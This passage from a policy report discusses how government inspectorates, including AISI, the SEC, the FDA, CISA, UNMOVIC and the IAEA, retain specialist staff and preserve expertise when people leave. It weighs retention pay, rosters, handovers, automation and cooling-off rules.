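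At Level 5, AISI's allowance for technical staff adds between £43,380 and £53,380 to a salary of £61,620. At the highest level, it makes up almost half of total pay. Levels 6 and 7 have the same salary, so a promotion from one to the other increases only the allowance, which carries no pension contributions. Outsiders can't tell how many people the allowance keeps, because AISI does not publish its staff turnover and gives the allowance to technical staff in general, which leaves no similar group without it for comparison.

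The SEC tried several kinds of special pay before Congress let it set its own pay scale in 2002. The plan it then sent to Congress, *Pay Parity Implementation*, reports that more than 1,300 people, over 40% of the staff, had left in four years. Examiners who left in 1999 had stayed an average of 1.9 years, compared with 2.9 years for those who left in 1992. Staff shortages delayed regulatory work such as issuing guidance, according to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002).

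In 1992 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment rules, allowed the SEC to pay experienced lawyers and accountants about 10% extra. The SEC found that this helped at first. But from 1994 other federal employees received yearly raises linked to local pay. People on the special rates could not get these raises, so their advantage shrank. AISI's unchanged maximum could lose value in a similar way.

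The Office approved new special rates in March 2001 and extended them to examiners. Turnover at the SEC fell sharply in that fiscal year.

| Staff | SEC, 2000 | SEC, 2001 | All federal agencies, 2000 | All federal agencies, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 17.5% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Accountants | 13.8% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| Examiners | 13.9% | 9.3% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| All permanent staff | 13.8% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 6.4% |

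Federal lawyers generally are a rough comparison group for SEC lawyers. Their turnover fell by 1.6 percentage points, while turnover among SEC lawyers fell by 7.6 points, so special pay might explain the six-point difference. However, the new rates covered only about half of the fiscal year. The technology boom had also just ended, which probably reduced hiring by law firms, and that would have affected SEC lawyers more than most government lawyers. Turnover in GS-15, one of the SEC's most senior grades, barely changed, falling from 11.5% to 11.0%.

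Other financial regulators paid up to 40% more than the SEC. Congress had freed them from the usual pay limits during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. An SEC examiner could therefore get a large raise for nearly the same work without leaving government. GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2001), a survey of current and former staff, found that inadequate pay was the main reason for leaving, though staff also complained of limited opportunities for advancement. The respondents included 336 former employees, 69% of those GAO approached.

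GAO repeated the survey after the 2002 reform. Its *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) found that staff were much happier with their pay and with flexible working, but less happy with their immediate supervisors, communication from management and the appraisal system. GAO said only that staff remained satisfied with their jobs overall, although Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004) presented the results as a rise in job satisfaction.

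The second survey can't show how many people the reform kept, because GAO measured satisfaction rather than departures and dropped the earlier questions about future plans and reasons for leaving. The survey also excluded anyone hired in the previous three years. The people who were unhappiest with their pay in 2001 may have left by 2004, which would raise average satisfaction even if the reform had no effect.

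### Why drug inspectors leave

The FDA's experience shows that pay can be the wrong remedy for staff losses, or an incomplete one. From October 2021 to June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into its main pool of about 230 drug inspection posts and lost the same number, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). Turnover was 22% in both 2022 and 2023, more than twice the rate across the office that employs the investigators. The pool's vacancy rate rose from 9% to 16%. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that vacancies in the pool and two smaller groups that inspect abroad rose from 25 in 2021 to 73 in 2023, then fell to 51.

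Hiring one investigator for each one lost did not preserve the FDA's inspection capacity. New investigators need two to three years before they can inspect foreign plants alone, and 36% of investigators had not reached that point in June 2024. Experienced investigators also completed fewer inspections because they were training new ones. The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, 36% fewer than in 2019, and attributed the drop largely to reduced investigator capacity.

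Most of the investigators who left the pool stayed at the FDA rather than going to drug companies. Of the 105, 61% took other jobs at the agency, 29% left it and 10% retired. Among those who transferred to the FDA's other centers, at least 29% received a raise, averaging 30%, but at least 42% moved for the same salary. This second group must have moved for reasons other than higher pay.

FDA officials named travel as the biggest cause of attrition. Investigators spend 25% to 75% of their time travelling, according to their job descriptions, and one spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China. They often travel abroad alone, and one told GAO about being assaulted on a trip. The FDA now relies more on European regulators' reports for plants in Europe, so it needs fewer inspections there, but a larger share of the remaining trips are to India and China.

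The FDA dealt with pay first because managers already had the power to change it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets the agency exceed the standard federal scale for some scientific and technical posts, and Congress widened this power in 2022. The higher bands raise an investigator's maximum pay by only 2% to 7%, depending on grade, and leave the minimum unchanged. For one senior grade in the Washington area, the maximum rose from $153,354 to $164,260. Some colleagues got a 30% increase by transferring.

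Special pay had also drawn some investigators out of inspection and into other FDA jobs, such as those in the centers that review medicines, because the agency first used the higher bands mainly for those jobs. A government that creates a special pay scale for one team may draw staff away from other teams.

The FDA moved its specialist foreign inspection team onto the new pay scale before the general pool. Between November 2021 and June 2024, the team went from 10 of 20 posts filled to 18 of 21, while vacancies in the general pool grew. Higher pay may have helped, but the FDA had also increased a cash incentive for foreign trips and recruited more actively. The team takes its members from the general pool, so filling its posts probably created some of the vacancies there. GAO found in 2024 that attrition had persisted among another group of FDA investigators, who inspect biomedical research,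 despite higher pay and help with student loans.

The FDA discussed reducing foreign travel or giving investigators temporary posts without it, but made no plan because either change would have caused it to miss its inspection targets. Less travel could eventually make up for the lost inspections by improving retention. If it halved turnover to 11%, fewer vacancies and more experience would raise the staff's capacity by about 13%, and each investigator could spend 12% less time on inspections without reducing the total. This estimate assumes that posts take as long to fill as they do now and that newcomers start at 0.7 of full proficiency, as in the model fitted to factory audits. However, the FDA would lose inspections immediately and wait years for the gain. In March 2026 it told GAO that it was looking for ways to reduce the burden on investigators.

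### Retention incentives

A retention incentive is extra pay offered on condition that a person stays. Managers can try to direct it at the few people they are most likely to lose, but it is hard to know who those people are or whether the payment changed their minds.

Shortly before its reform, the SEC was paying 53 employees allowances worth 5% to 20% of their salaries. Seven recipients, or about one in eight, left in the 2001 fiscal year, a higher rate than for the staff as a whole. Managers presumably gave the allowances to people who were likely to leave, so the higher rate does not show that the allowances failed. They could have kept most of the recipients, if all had been about to resign, or had no effect, if none had been.

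The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks from hackers and is unconnected to CAISI, ran a much larger scheme. Its predecessor started it in 2015 for staff who might leave for better-paid private jobs. MeriTalk described payments of 10% for groups of employees based on their duties, and 20% to 25% for individuals with approved certifications. Smalley reported in *DHS inspector general* that the scheme cost more than $138 million from 2020 to 2024.

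In September 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, concluded that CISA had wasted much of the opportunity its incentive offered. FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program* reports that auditors found 240 recipients whose jobs were not directly related to cybersecurity. CISA had also made $1.4 million in questionable back payments to 348 people, and its personnel office had kept no records of who received the incentive or how much.

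These errors account for only part of the cost. Smalley reported that staff without critical skills got $21,000 to $25,000 a year. If all 240 were paid that in the same year, they received about a fifth of the average annual spending of $28 million. Most of the money therefore probably went to people in cybersecurity jobs, but those people were not necessarily about to leave. The scheme covered nearly half of CISA's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). A payment that broad is closer to a general raise, and CISA lacked the records to compare recipients with anyone else.

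Several employees told Cybersecurity Dive that the incentive was a big part of why they had stayed. They stood to gain from keeping it, but they spoke anonymously, and some agreed that colleagues had abused the scheme.

The U.S. Coast Guard asks for more evidence before it pays a similar incentive. Managers must apply in writing to headquarters and should show that the employee is likely to leave, for example with a written job offer from outside government, a supervisor's letter, or an analysis of attrition in the office. Asking for a job offer directs money to people who could leave, but it also gives staff a reason to seek outside offers, and some will accept them.

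CISA decided to end its incentive instead of narrowing it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency planned to stop the payments in April 2026 for staff outside cybersecurity and by the end of September for everyone else. A newer system, which can pay above the usual federal cap, was supposed to replace the incentive. But existing employees had to compete for posts in that system, and more than 70% of the Cybersecurity Division was receiving the incentive.

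The effect of ending the incentive will be hard to measure because CISA was already losing staff for political reasons. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 1,000 people left in the first months of President Trump's second term, about 600 of them through a second buyout offer. The department was also paying other CISA staff to stay in 2025.

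### When a bonus pays for itself

A retention bonus also goes to people who would have stayed without it. It covers its cost if the departures it prevents would have cost at least as much as all the bonuses combined. For example, a team might have 20 AI evaluators who each earn £110,000, the middle of AISI's Level 5, and lose four of them in a normal year. Including pension contributions, each evaluator costs the body about £128,000 a year.

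A 20% bonus for everyone costs £440,000 a year, before employer taxes. The cost of one exit depends on these assumptions:

- The post stands empty for six months, during which the body loses the work but saves the pay.
- The successor starts at 0.7 of full proficiency and improves with a time constant of two years. Over time, this adds up to 0.6 years of lost work.
- Training the successor takes three months of an experienced colleague's time.
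- Recruitment and vetting cost £20,000.

If an experienced evaluator's work is worth exactly what it costs, the vacancy has no net cost and the departure costs about £129,000. If the work is worth twice as much, which seems reasonable for a body that exists to find serious dangers, the departure costs about £302,000.

| Who receives the 20% bonus | Yearly bill | Exits to prevent at £129,000 each | Exits to prevent at £302,000 each |
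|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 evaluators | £440,000 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| The five most likely to leave | £110,000 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

At the lower cost, a bonus for everyone would have to prevent nearly all of the four expected exits, while a bonus for the five people most likely to leave would have to prevent slightly less than one. Paying an individual £22,000 is worthwhile only if it lowers that person's chance of leaving in the year by at least 17 percentage points, or seven points at the higher cost. In either case, the bonus is not worth paying to someone with only a 5% chance of leaving.

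The SEC's figures for 2001 allow a rough check of whether a bonus for everyone could work. A 10% bonus for the whole team would cost £220,000. If it lowered turnover by six percentage points, the most that the comparison with other federal lawyers suggests, it would prevent 1.2 exits a year, saving £155,000 at the lower cost per exit and £362,000 at the higher one. So even on this favourable reading of the evidence, paying everyone a bonus is worthwhile only if their work is worth considerably more than their salaries.

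The calculation treats all exits alike, but losing the only person who can operate a technique does more harm than losing one of ten. Managers who can offer extra pay to only a few people should therefore consider what the team could no longer detect if each person left, as well as who has the best outside offer. They should also keep records of the people they decided not to give extra pay. If a body could afford extra pay for only half of the eligible staff and chose them by lot, it could compare the two halves a year later, though a team of 20 would be too small to give a clear result.

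### Fairness to colleagues

Targeted pay is cheaper than raising everyone's pay, but colleagues who do not get it may resent it. At AISI's Level 5, a technical employee's allowance adds 70% to 87% to the basic salary. A policy adviser on the same basic salary presumably gets no allowance, even if both work on the same evaluation.

The employees who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive disagreed about who should receive the incentive. One argued that people who write cybersecurity strategy or explain ransomware to the public need to understand the subject, even though they never analyze malware. That is a fair point about the skills the job needs, but the incentive was meant for people whom CISA would struggle to keep or replace, and the auditors could not identify a shortage of such people in these offices.

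Giving retention payments to more people reduces resentment, but many of them would have stayed anyway. It is probably better to publish the criteria, set an end date for each payment, and let anyone in a shortage speciality apply. Permanent differences in duties should be reflected in the salary scale, where everybody can see them.

Performance pay can resolve one complaint about pay but create another if staff do not trust the appraisals. The SEC included merit pay in its 2002 plan and introduced a new appraisal system in 2003. In GAO's survey the next year, staff were more dissatisfied than in 2001 with how consistently managers applied the appraisal system and how well it motivated people.

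Staff also come to depend on payments that managers call temporary. CISA described its incentive as a stopgap until the new system was ready, but paid it for about a decade, and some employees stood to lose up to 25% of their salary when it ended. If a body cannot afford to continue an incentive, the payments may only delay departures, and ending them could cause several at once.

### Bidding against companies

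AISI cannot outbid AI developers. The evaluator in the earlier example gives up about £2.1 million over four years by staying, so a yearly bonus of £22,000 covers around 4% of the loss. A developer could also match that bonus for the whole team for £440,000 a year, a very small sum for such a company. The bonus can only change the minds of people who were already close to staying.

There may be many such people, since many of AISI's staff turned down company packages before they joined. They may weigh their pay against a nonprofit salary, a London mortgage or a partner's job elsewhere. The SEC made a similar distinction in its plan. It accepted that it could never match law firms' pay and thought it should not try, but it objected to losing people to other regulators that paid more for the same work.

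The SEC and FDA cases suggest that public bodies should first check how much of their competition for staff comes from elsewhere in government, because matching another agency's pay costs far less than matching a company's. When an inspector takes a desk job in another government office, the government keeps the person but the inspectorate loses an inspector. If raising the inspectorate's pay only moves the shortage to another office, the government has to decide which post matters more.

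Extra pay also can't compensate for work that people find pointless or insecure.

### Careers, contracts and faster hiring

In many organisations, an expert has to become a manager to earn more, so a body can lose an inspector even when no one resigns. Senior technical grades let people earn more while still inspecting or testing. The FDA has three grades of senior investigator and reserves the upper two for people with experience at the agency, which gives junior staff a reason to stay. AISI bases its pay levels on the scope of the role and relevant experience. Neither has published a comparison showing that such grades reduce turnover, but the SEC staff's complaint about limited advancement suggests the grades could help.

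These grades cost little if they go only to exceptional people, but managers may be tempted to promote anyone who threatens to leave. A long-serving specialist in one of a few senior posts can also block the promotion of several younger colleagues. Reviewing the post regularly, and leaving the specialist free to return to an ordinary grade, would reduce that risk.

The trade-off is clearer for research time, which leaves less time for other work. AISI gives staff five days a year for learning and development, about 2% of their working time, as well as money for conferences and freedom to pursue their own research ideas. A larger share could be worthwhile in a field where skills go out of date quickly. In the earlier model, with a quarter of skills going out of date each year and 25% turnover, average proficiency is 0.50. If giving staff 10% of their time for research lowered both rates to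 20%, average proficiency would rise to 0.56, which would exactly make up for the lost working time before counting any value in the research itself.

Letting staff publish adds almost nothing to salary costs, although publications also help them find other jobs. Evaluators cannot publish every method of attack, so a body needs rules that separate security risks from findings that are only embarrassing. CAISI's halt to publication shows how quickly officials can withdraw this benefit.

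Permanent contracts should appeal to people who would otherwise start looking for work before a fixed term ends. The IAEA and the OPCW would have to change their service limits to offer them. Elsewhere, the value of a permanent contract depends on whether staff believe the government will honour it. According to Frazier, the Biden administration had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 and planned to hire many more. Within months, the new administration was planning the dismissals at NIST.

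Faster hiring shortens the time posts stay empty after specialists leave, although it does not stop them leaving. In the break-even example, filling a post in three months instead of six saves about £32,000 per exit if the work is worth twice its cost. AISI can already sponsor visas for technical recruits of almost all nationalities. Vetting is harder to speed up, and the strictest clearance usually requires at least ten years' residence in the UK. Some AISI roles need no such vetting, so the institute could let recruits start on less sensitive work where the rules allow it.

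CISA has been slow to replace the staff it lost, even after waiving its hiring limits. In *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September that about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for clearance. According to IBTimes UK, the White House later said CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months. Even if all of them arrive, CISA will have replaced only about 600 of the roughly 1,000 people who left in early 2025, and many of the recruits will still have to learn the job.

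## Keeping capability when specialists leave

Some specialists will leave no matter what a body pays them, so it also needs ways to carry on without them. It can borrow experts, record what its staff know, build their skills into software, or keep former staff on call.

### Borrowed and rostered inspectors in Iraq

Two United Nations bodies that inspected Iraq allow a comparison between borrowed staff and direct employees. The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Almost all of UNSCOM's staff were on secondment, meaning they worked there temporarily while still employed by their home organisations. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in 1999 and hired its own staff.

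UNSCOM had no regular budget, but secondment gave it skilled people quickly. Its first team was in Iraq within two months. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, many countries sent their best experts in the early years but offered less experienced people later. UNSCOM also could not always get the same inspectors back for a follow-up visit, so new ones spent much of their time learning about the sites and the Iraqi officials. Only a small core of experts provided continuity.

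Borrowed staff also made UNSCOM look less independent. Iraq complained that a few governments were using the inspections to collect intelligence. Findlay wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* that Iraq used these allegations as an excuse to expel first the American inspectors and then everyone else. UNSCOM's use of borrowed staff thus gave Iraq a pretext for ending the inspections, which reduced detection far more than losing any one expert could have.

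UNMOVIC's founding plan of April 2000 made most staff UN employees (United Nations, 2000). The UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC could accept government-paid experts only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to inform the British government when it hired British nationals (Hansard, 2002).

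The change of employer left UNMOVIC with perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for the new posts. UNMOVIC built up a core staff in New York, 67 people according to The Independent, and a roster of outside specialists whom it trained in advance and hired on short contracts when needed.

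| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the inspectors | Mostly their own governments | The United Nations |
| Training before deployment | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for everyone |
| Nationalities | About 12 | More than 50 on the roster |
| Start of inspections | Within two months of its founding | Nearly three years after its founding, but about three weeks after getting permission |

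UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq in 111 days. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no undeclared chemical or biological weapons programme. The US-led Iraq Survey Group later spent more than six times as long in the country and did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions, a more thorough check than most verification bodies' findings have had.

That record does not prove that UNMOVIC's staffing was better. Facing an invasion, Iraq let UNMOVIC into every site it asked to visit, whereas Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM. UNMOVIC also had newer equipment and could train its inspectors properly during the three years Iraq kept it out. In a crisis like that of 1991, UNMOVIC might have had to borrow people too. The comparison of the two staffing systems also comes largely from UNMOVIC itself.

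Even UNMOVIC never had enough experienced people. It meant to rotate staff between inspecting and analysing so that each group would understand the other's work, but both divisions wanted the same few experts at the same time. UNMOVIC described the result as a "tug of war". Some skills were scarce everywhere, because very few people have produced chemical or biological agents in bulk, and most of them come from a handful of countries.

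Even with a long roster, a body can have nobody available who knows a particular technique. UNMOVIC at one point had 383 experts on its roster, 33 of whom already worked for it in New York. If each of the other 350 had a 30% chance of being free at short notice, an average of 105 would be available. But if only three of them knew a certain technique, there would be a 34% chance that none of the three was free.

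Rosters also need money between crises. After its inspectors left Iraq in 2003, UNMOVIC kept its roster and 60 headquarters staff on about $12 million a year. Findlay wanted the UN to turn UNMOVIC into a permanent inspectorate, but the United States preferred to wind it down, and the Security Council closed it in 2007. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, had warned that without a standing body the UN would have to investigate biological weapons with hastily assembled, unevenly trained inspectors who had never worked together.

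An AI evaluation body could build a similar roster from universities, nonprofits and its own former staff, but would have to use it often. In the earlier model, if a quarter of an evaluator's skills go out of date each year, someone who does no testing for two years keeps about 60% of their proficiency. Regular exercises would slow the decline and let the body check which members still respond when called.

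### Support programmes and trainees

Governments still lend people to the IAEA through support programmes. Member states pay for "cost-free experts" to work at the Agency, and for junior professional officers, who are earlier in their careers. The US programme recruits through an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One of its experts, Alexis Trahan, joined the section that develops safeguards concepts and approaches, according to the laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards*.

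Lending an expert to design a method probably threatens the Agency's independence less than lending one to inspect a suspect site, because colleagues from other countries can check the design. The Agency also keeps the method or software when the expert goes home, but it needs someone on its own staff who understands the work well enough to correct or update it.

The lending country should also benefit when it gets back someone who knows how the IAEA works. Gallucci and Poe (2015), in *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization*, studied whether this happens in the United States. They interviewed 11 people who had returned from the Agency and then sent an online survey to 35, of whom 20 replied. The respondents included regular IAEA employees, cost-free experts and junior officers.

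Most came home smoothly and found jobs connected with safeguards, and 90% thought they had gained valuable expertise. But more than half spent less than one day a week on safeguards, and a quarter spent no time on it. The main reason was a lack of funding for safeguards projects. One former inspector had spent years using verification equipment in the field, but then had an administrative job at a company that made it.

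Only 20 people replied, so these percentages are imprecise, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. Still, 65% wanted to spend more time on safeguards. A country or agency looking for a reserve of trained inspectors could start with people like them. Gallucci and Poe instead recommended that the US government encourage these people to offer their skills to other agencies, which would help their careers but take them further from safeguards.

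Traineeships are meant to create specialists rather than borrow existing ones. The IAEA has run one since 1983 for young professionals, mainly from countries with little or no nuclear industry, according to its *Safeguards training*. The *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026) offers up to nine places for about eight months. Trainees get roughly €2,050 a month after the first month, and the Agency asks them not to bring their families to Vienna. It does not promise them a job afterwards, but they may compete for one.

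The programme is meant to produce candidates for both the IAEA and national nuclear authorities, and these aims conflict. Many successful trainees take jobs at the Agency or elsewhere instead of taking their skills home. That helps the IAEA recruit and eases its shortage of staff from developing countries, but the trainee's government may be left with nobody who can keep accurate nuclear records. Inspectors rely on those records, so the Agency's work suffers too. Requiring trainees to go home for a few years would help their governments but would delay or prevent some good applications to the Agency.

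Traineeships also cannot fill sudden gaps. The Agency prefers trainees with two years' related experience, but its 2025 inspector vacancy required five. A trainee who started with two years would have less than three at the end of the course, and so could not apply for that inspector post for at least two more years.

### Written records and handovers

Before a specialist leaves, a body can try to record what they know or pass it on to a colleague. The IAEA's *Knowledge Management in the Department of Safeguards* outlines a process for planned departures. Knowledge management staff help to identify what knowledge the department would lose and which parts matter most. They then choose how to pass on each part, such as through a document, a briefing, a training session or storytelling, in which the leaver describes past cases.

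The interviews include co-workers as well as the person leaving. This is sensible because experts often forget that they had to learn something, and their colleagues can recall what they keep having to ask them. The method takes a lot of time, so a department can use it only for some departures, and it helps little with sudden resignations. The last step is to evaluate how well the method worked, but the Agency does not seem to have published any results.

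Some records build up without anyone writing a handover note. Since 2017, governments have been able to send declarations and reports to the IAEA through a secure web portal that keeps a history of the exchanges. The IAEA considers this log an aid to institutional memory. A new analyst can look up what a country declared five years ago and how it answered a question about that declaration. The log will not include informal remarks by officials or the reason the previous analyst found an answer convincing.

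Good records can help a new body continue its predecessor's work, as they did at UNMOVIC. While Iraq refused to admit inspectors, UNMOVIC's staff analysed the huge archive UNSCOM had left and used it to choose which sites to visit first. When inspections resumed, teams first checked what had changed at declared sites since 1998, which they could do only because UNSCOM had recorded what was there. However, UNMOVIC also had former UNSCOM inspectors who could explain the files.

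Records usually omit what the expert did not think worth writing down. An inspection report describes the discrepancy but not the many things that looked normal. The log of an AI test contains every prompt but may not show why the evaluators dropped one line of attack and persisted with another. A newcomer who read the log of the AISI red team's six-hour attack on a chatbot would learn which prompts eventually worked, but not why the team thought it was worth continuing.

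Before a specialist leaves, a body could test its files by having the successor plan an inspection or an AI evaluation from them alone. The specialist would then point out what the plan was missing. This would probably reveal more than asking the specialist to write down everything important.

Secrecy also limits written records. UNMOVIC's plan gave staff access to its central database on a "need-to-know" basis. This protects inspection plans, but a newcomer may not know that a useful file exists. AI evaluators have the same problem with attack methods that work, because these would be dangerous if they leaked.

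A departing specialist can pass on more by working alongside a successor than by leaving a file, but the body has to pay both people during the overlap. In the earlier pay example, an evaluator cost about £128,000 a year, so a three-month overlap costs £32,000. If the overlap lets the successor start at 0.8 of full proficiency instead of 0.7, and the learning time constant is two years, it avoids the loss of 0.2 years of work. That work is worth about £26,000 if its value equals its cost, and £51,000 if its value is twice its cost. On these assumptions, an overlap makes sense mainly for specialists whose work is especially valuable.

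### Software and automation

When evaluators write their tests as software in a shared tool such as AISI's Inspect, colleagues can still run the tests after those evaluators leave. Recruits who used the same tool in a previous job also become useful sooner.

A set of old tests becomes less informative each year, because a new model may have as many weaknesses as the last one but different ones. If a test becomes public, its answers may also end up in the training data for later models, and a high score could then reflect memory more than ability. Somebody has to notice when a test no longer measures what it used to, and write a new one.

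The IAEA has gone further in automating routine work. By mid-2025 it had authorised software that uses deep learning, a form of AI, to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, and had validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA reported a "substantial reduction" in the time inspectors spend reviewing images, but gave no figure and did not compare what people and the software miss. Inspectors can spend the time they save on work that requires more judgement.

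The Agency has also turned some expert judgement into standard procedure. It decides where to concentrate its checks in a country by working out the routes by which that country could get material for a weapon and how long each would take. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing enough material for a bomb. Staff now use these times and new software tools to sort the routes by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. By mid-2025 the Agency had used the revised method for 45 countries.

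This should make the Agency less dependent on any one analyst. According to the IAEA, the results have been consistent, well documented and reproducible, but they could still be wrong. If one of the standard times is too long, analysts may give too little attention to the same route in many countries, whereas analysts working separately would have made different mistakes. Several levels of managers and a committee review each plan, but they can catch such an error only if some of them know enough to question the standard figures.

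Automation can reduce the number of specialists a body needs while making each departure more damaging. Suppose software allows two specialists to do the work of eight, and each specialist has a 15% chance of leaving in a year. If they leave independently, the chance of losing at least half of them in a year is about 2% with eight specialists and about 28% with two.

The people who remain also have to check the software. Suppose a program reads AI test logs, and 2% of the logs it clears should not have been cleared. An expert who recognises every mistake has to reread 114 cleared logs to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. A newcomer who recognises half of them has to reread 230. A body that keeps the program but loses the expert may produce as many reports as before without realising that their quality has fallen.

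AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could take over more of an evaluator's work, such as inventing new attacks and deciding which to pursue. There is still little public evidence on how well they do this. An evaluation body could test them on models in which its staff had planted weaknesses, as it could with human newcomers. It would also need to watch for shared blind spots, especially if the agent runs on a model from the same developer as the one it is testing.

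Rockwood and colleagues recommended that the IAEA use new tools to aid human analysts, not replace them. That seems too cautious for routine work such as checking thousands of nearly identical images, since software could do most of it. The advice still seems right for deciding what to look for and whether to believe a reassuring result. A body that saves money through automation should probably spend some of it on a second person who understands each important tool.

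### Former staff, contractors and cooling-off periods

Staff can continue as advisers after they leave, as Irving has at AISI. A former specialist can sometimes answer a question in ten minutes that would take a successor a week, and may be willing to do so for little or no money. But the arrangement depends on goodwill, and the adviser's knowledge of the body's current work fades.

Advisers also have new interests. Irving's nonprofit competes with AISI for researchers, so he might reasonably stay out of decisions about AISI's recruitment and pay. Formal advisers can have divided loyalties too. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC each had a panel of commissioners who served as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. UNMOVIC found their advice useful but acknowledged that most of UNSCOM's commissioners, and some of its own, echoed their countries' political views.

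Outside contractors suit skills that a body needs only occasionally, but a body that contracts out everything may eventually have nobody who can judge the contractors' work. UNSCOM relied on outside teams to take and analyse samples. UNMOVIC developed its own sampling procedures and a screening laboratory, and kept arrangements with 11 laboratories around the world for further analysis. This let it do the first tests itself and judge whether the outside results made sense.

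In AI evaluation, the best contractors may also work for the developers, which would give them the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the factories they audit. An evaluation body could refuse to let contractors test their own clients' models, but because there are so few leading developers, that might exclude most experienced firms. It could instead require contractors to disclose their clients and have its own staff repeat a sample of the tests, particularly those that found no problems.

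A cooling-off rule bars people who leave from working for the organisations they oversaw until a set time has passed. It makes leniency less attractive, because any job a developer might give in return would come later and be less certain. It also gives the body time to change its methods before a former evaluator can reveal them, even unintentionally, to a new employer whose models the body tests.

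The rule can be expensive for staff. In the earlier example, a developer offered a package worth £650,000 a year, including shares. A one-year ban would cost an evaluator that amount, less whatever they earned elsewhere. In a fast-moving field, their skills would also be a year out of date when they returned to work on leading models. The rule would probably deter some people who plan to spend two or three years in government from applying.

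The body could soften the rule by continuing to pay leavers during the ban. If four evaluators on £110,000 left a team of 20 each year to join developers, paying their salaries would cost £440,000 a year, as much as a 20% bonus for the whole team. The leavers could then help their successors without also working for a developer. A paid ban of three months would cost a quarter as much and would cover the period when successors have the most questions.

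A less restrictive rule would require evaluators to tell their managers as soon as they start talking to a developer about a job, and to stop testing that developer's models. An evaluator whose team tests models from four developers could still work on those from the other three. The rule would miss evaluators who hope for a job but have not yet applied, as may have been the case with some of the lenient patent examiners. A body that struggles to recruit could still start with this rule and reserve longer bans for the few senior people who decide which models to test and what to publish.
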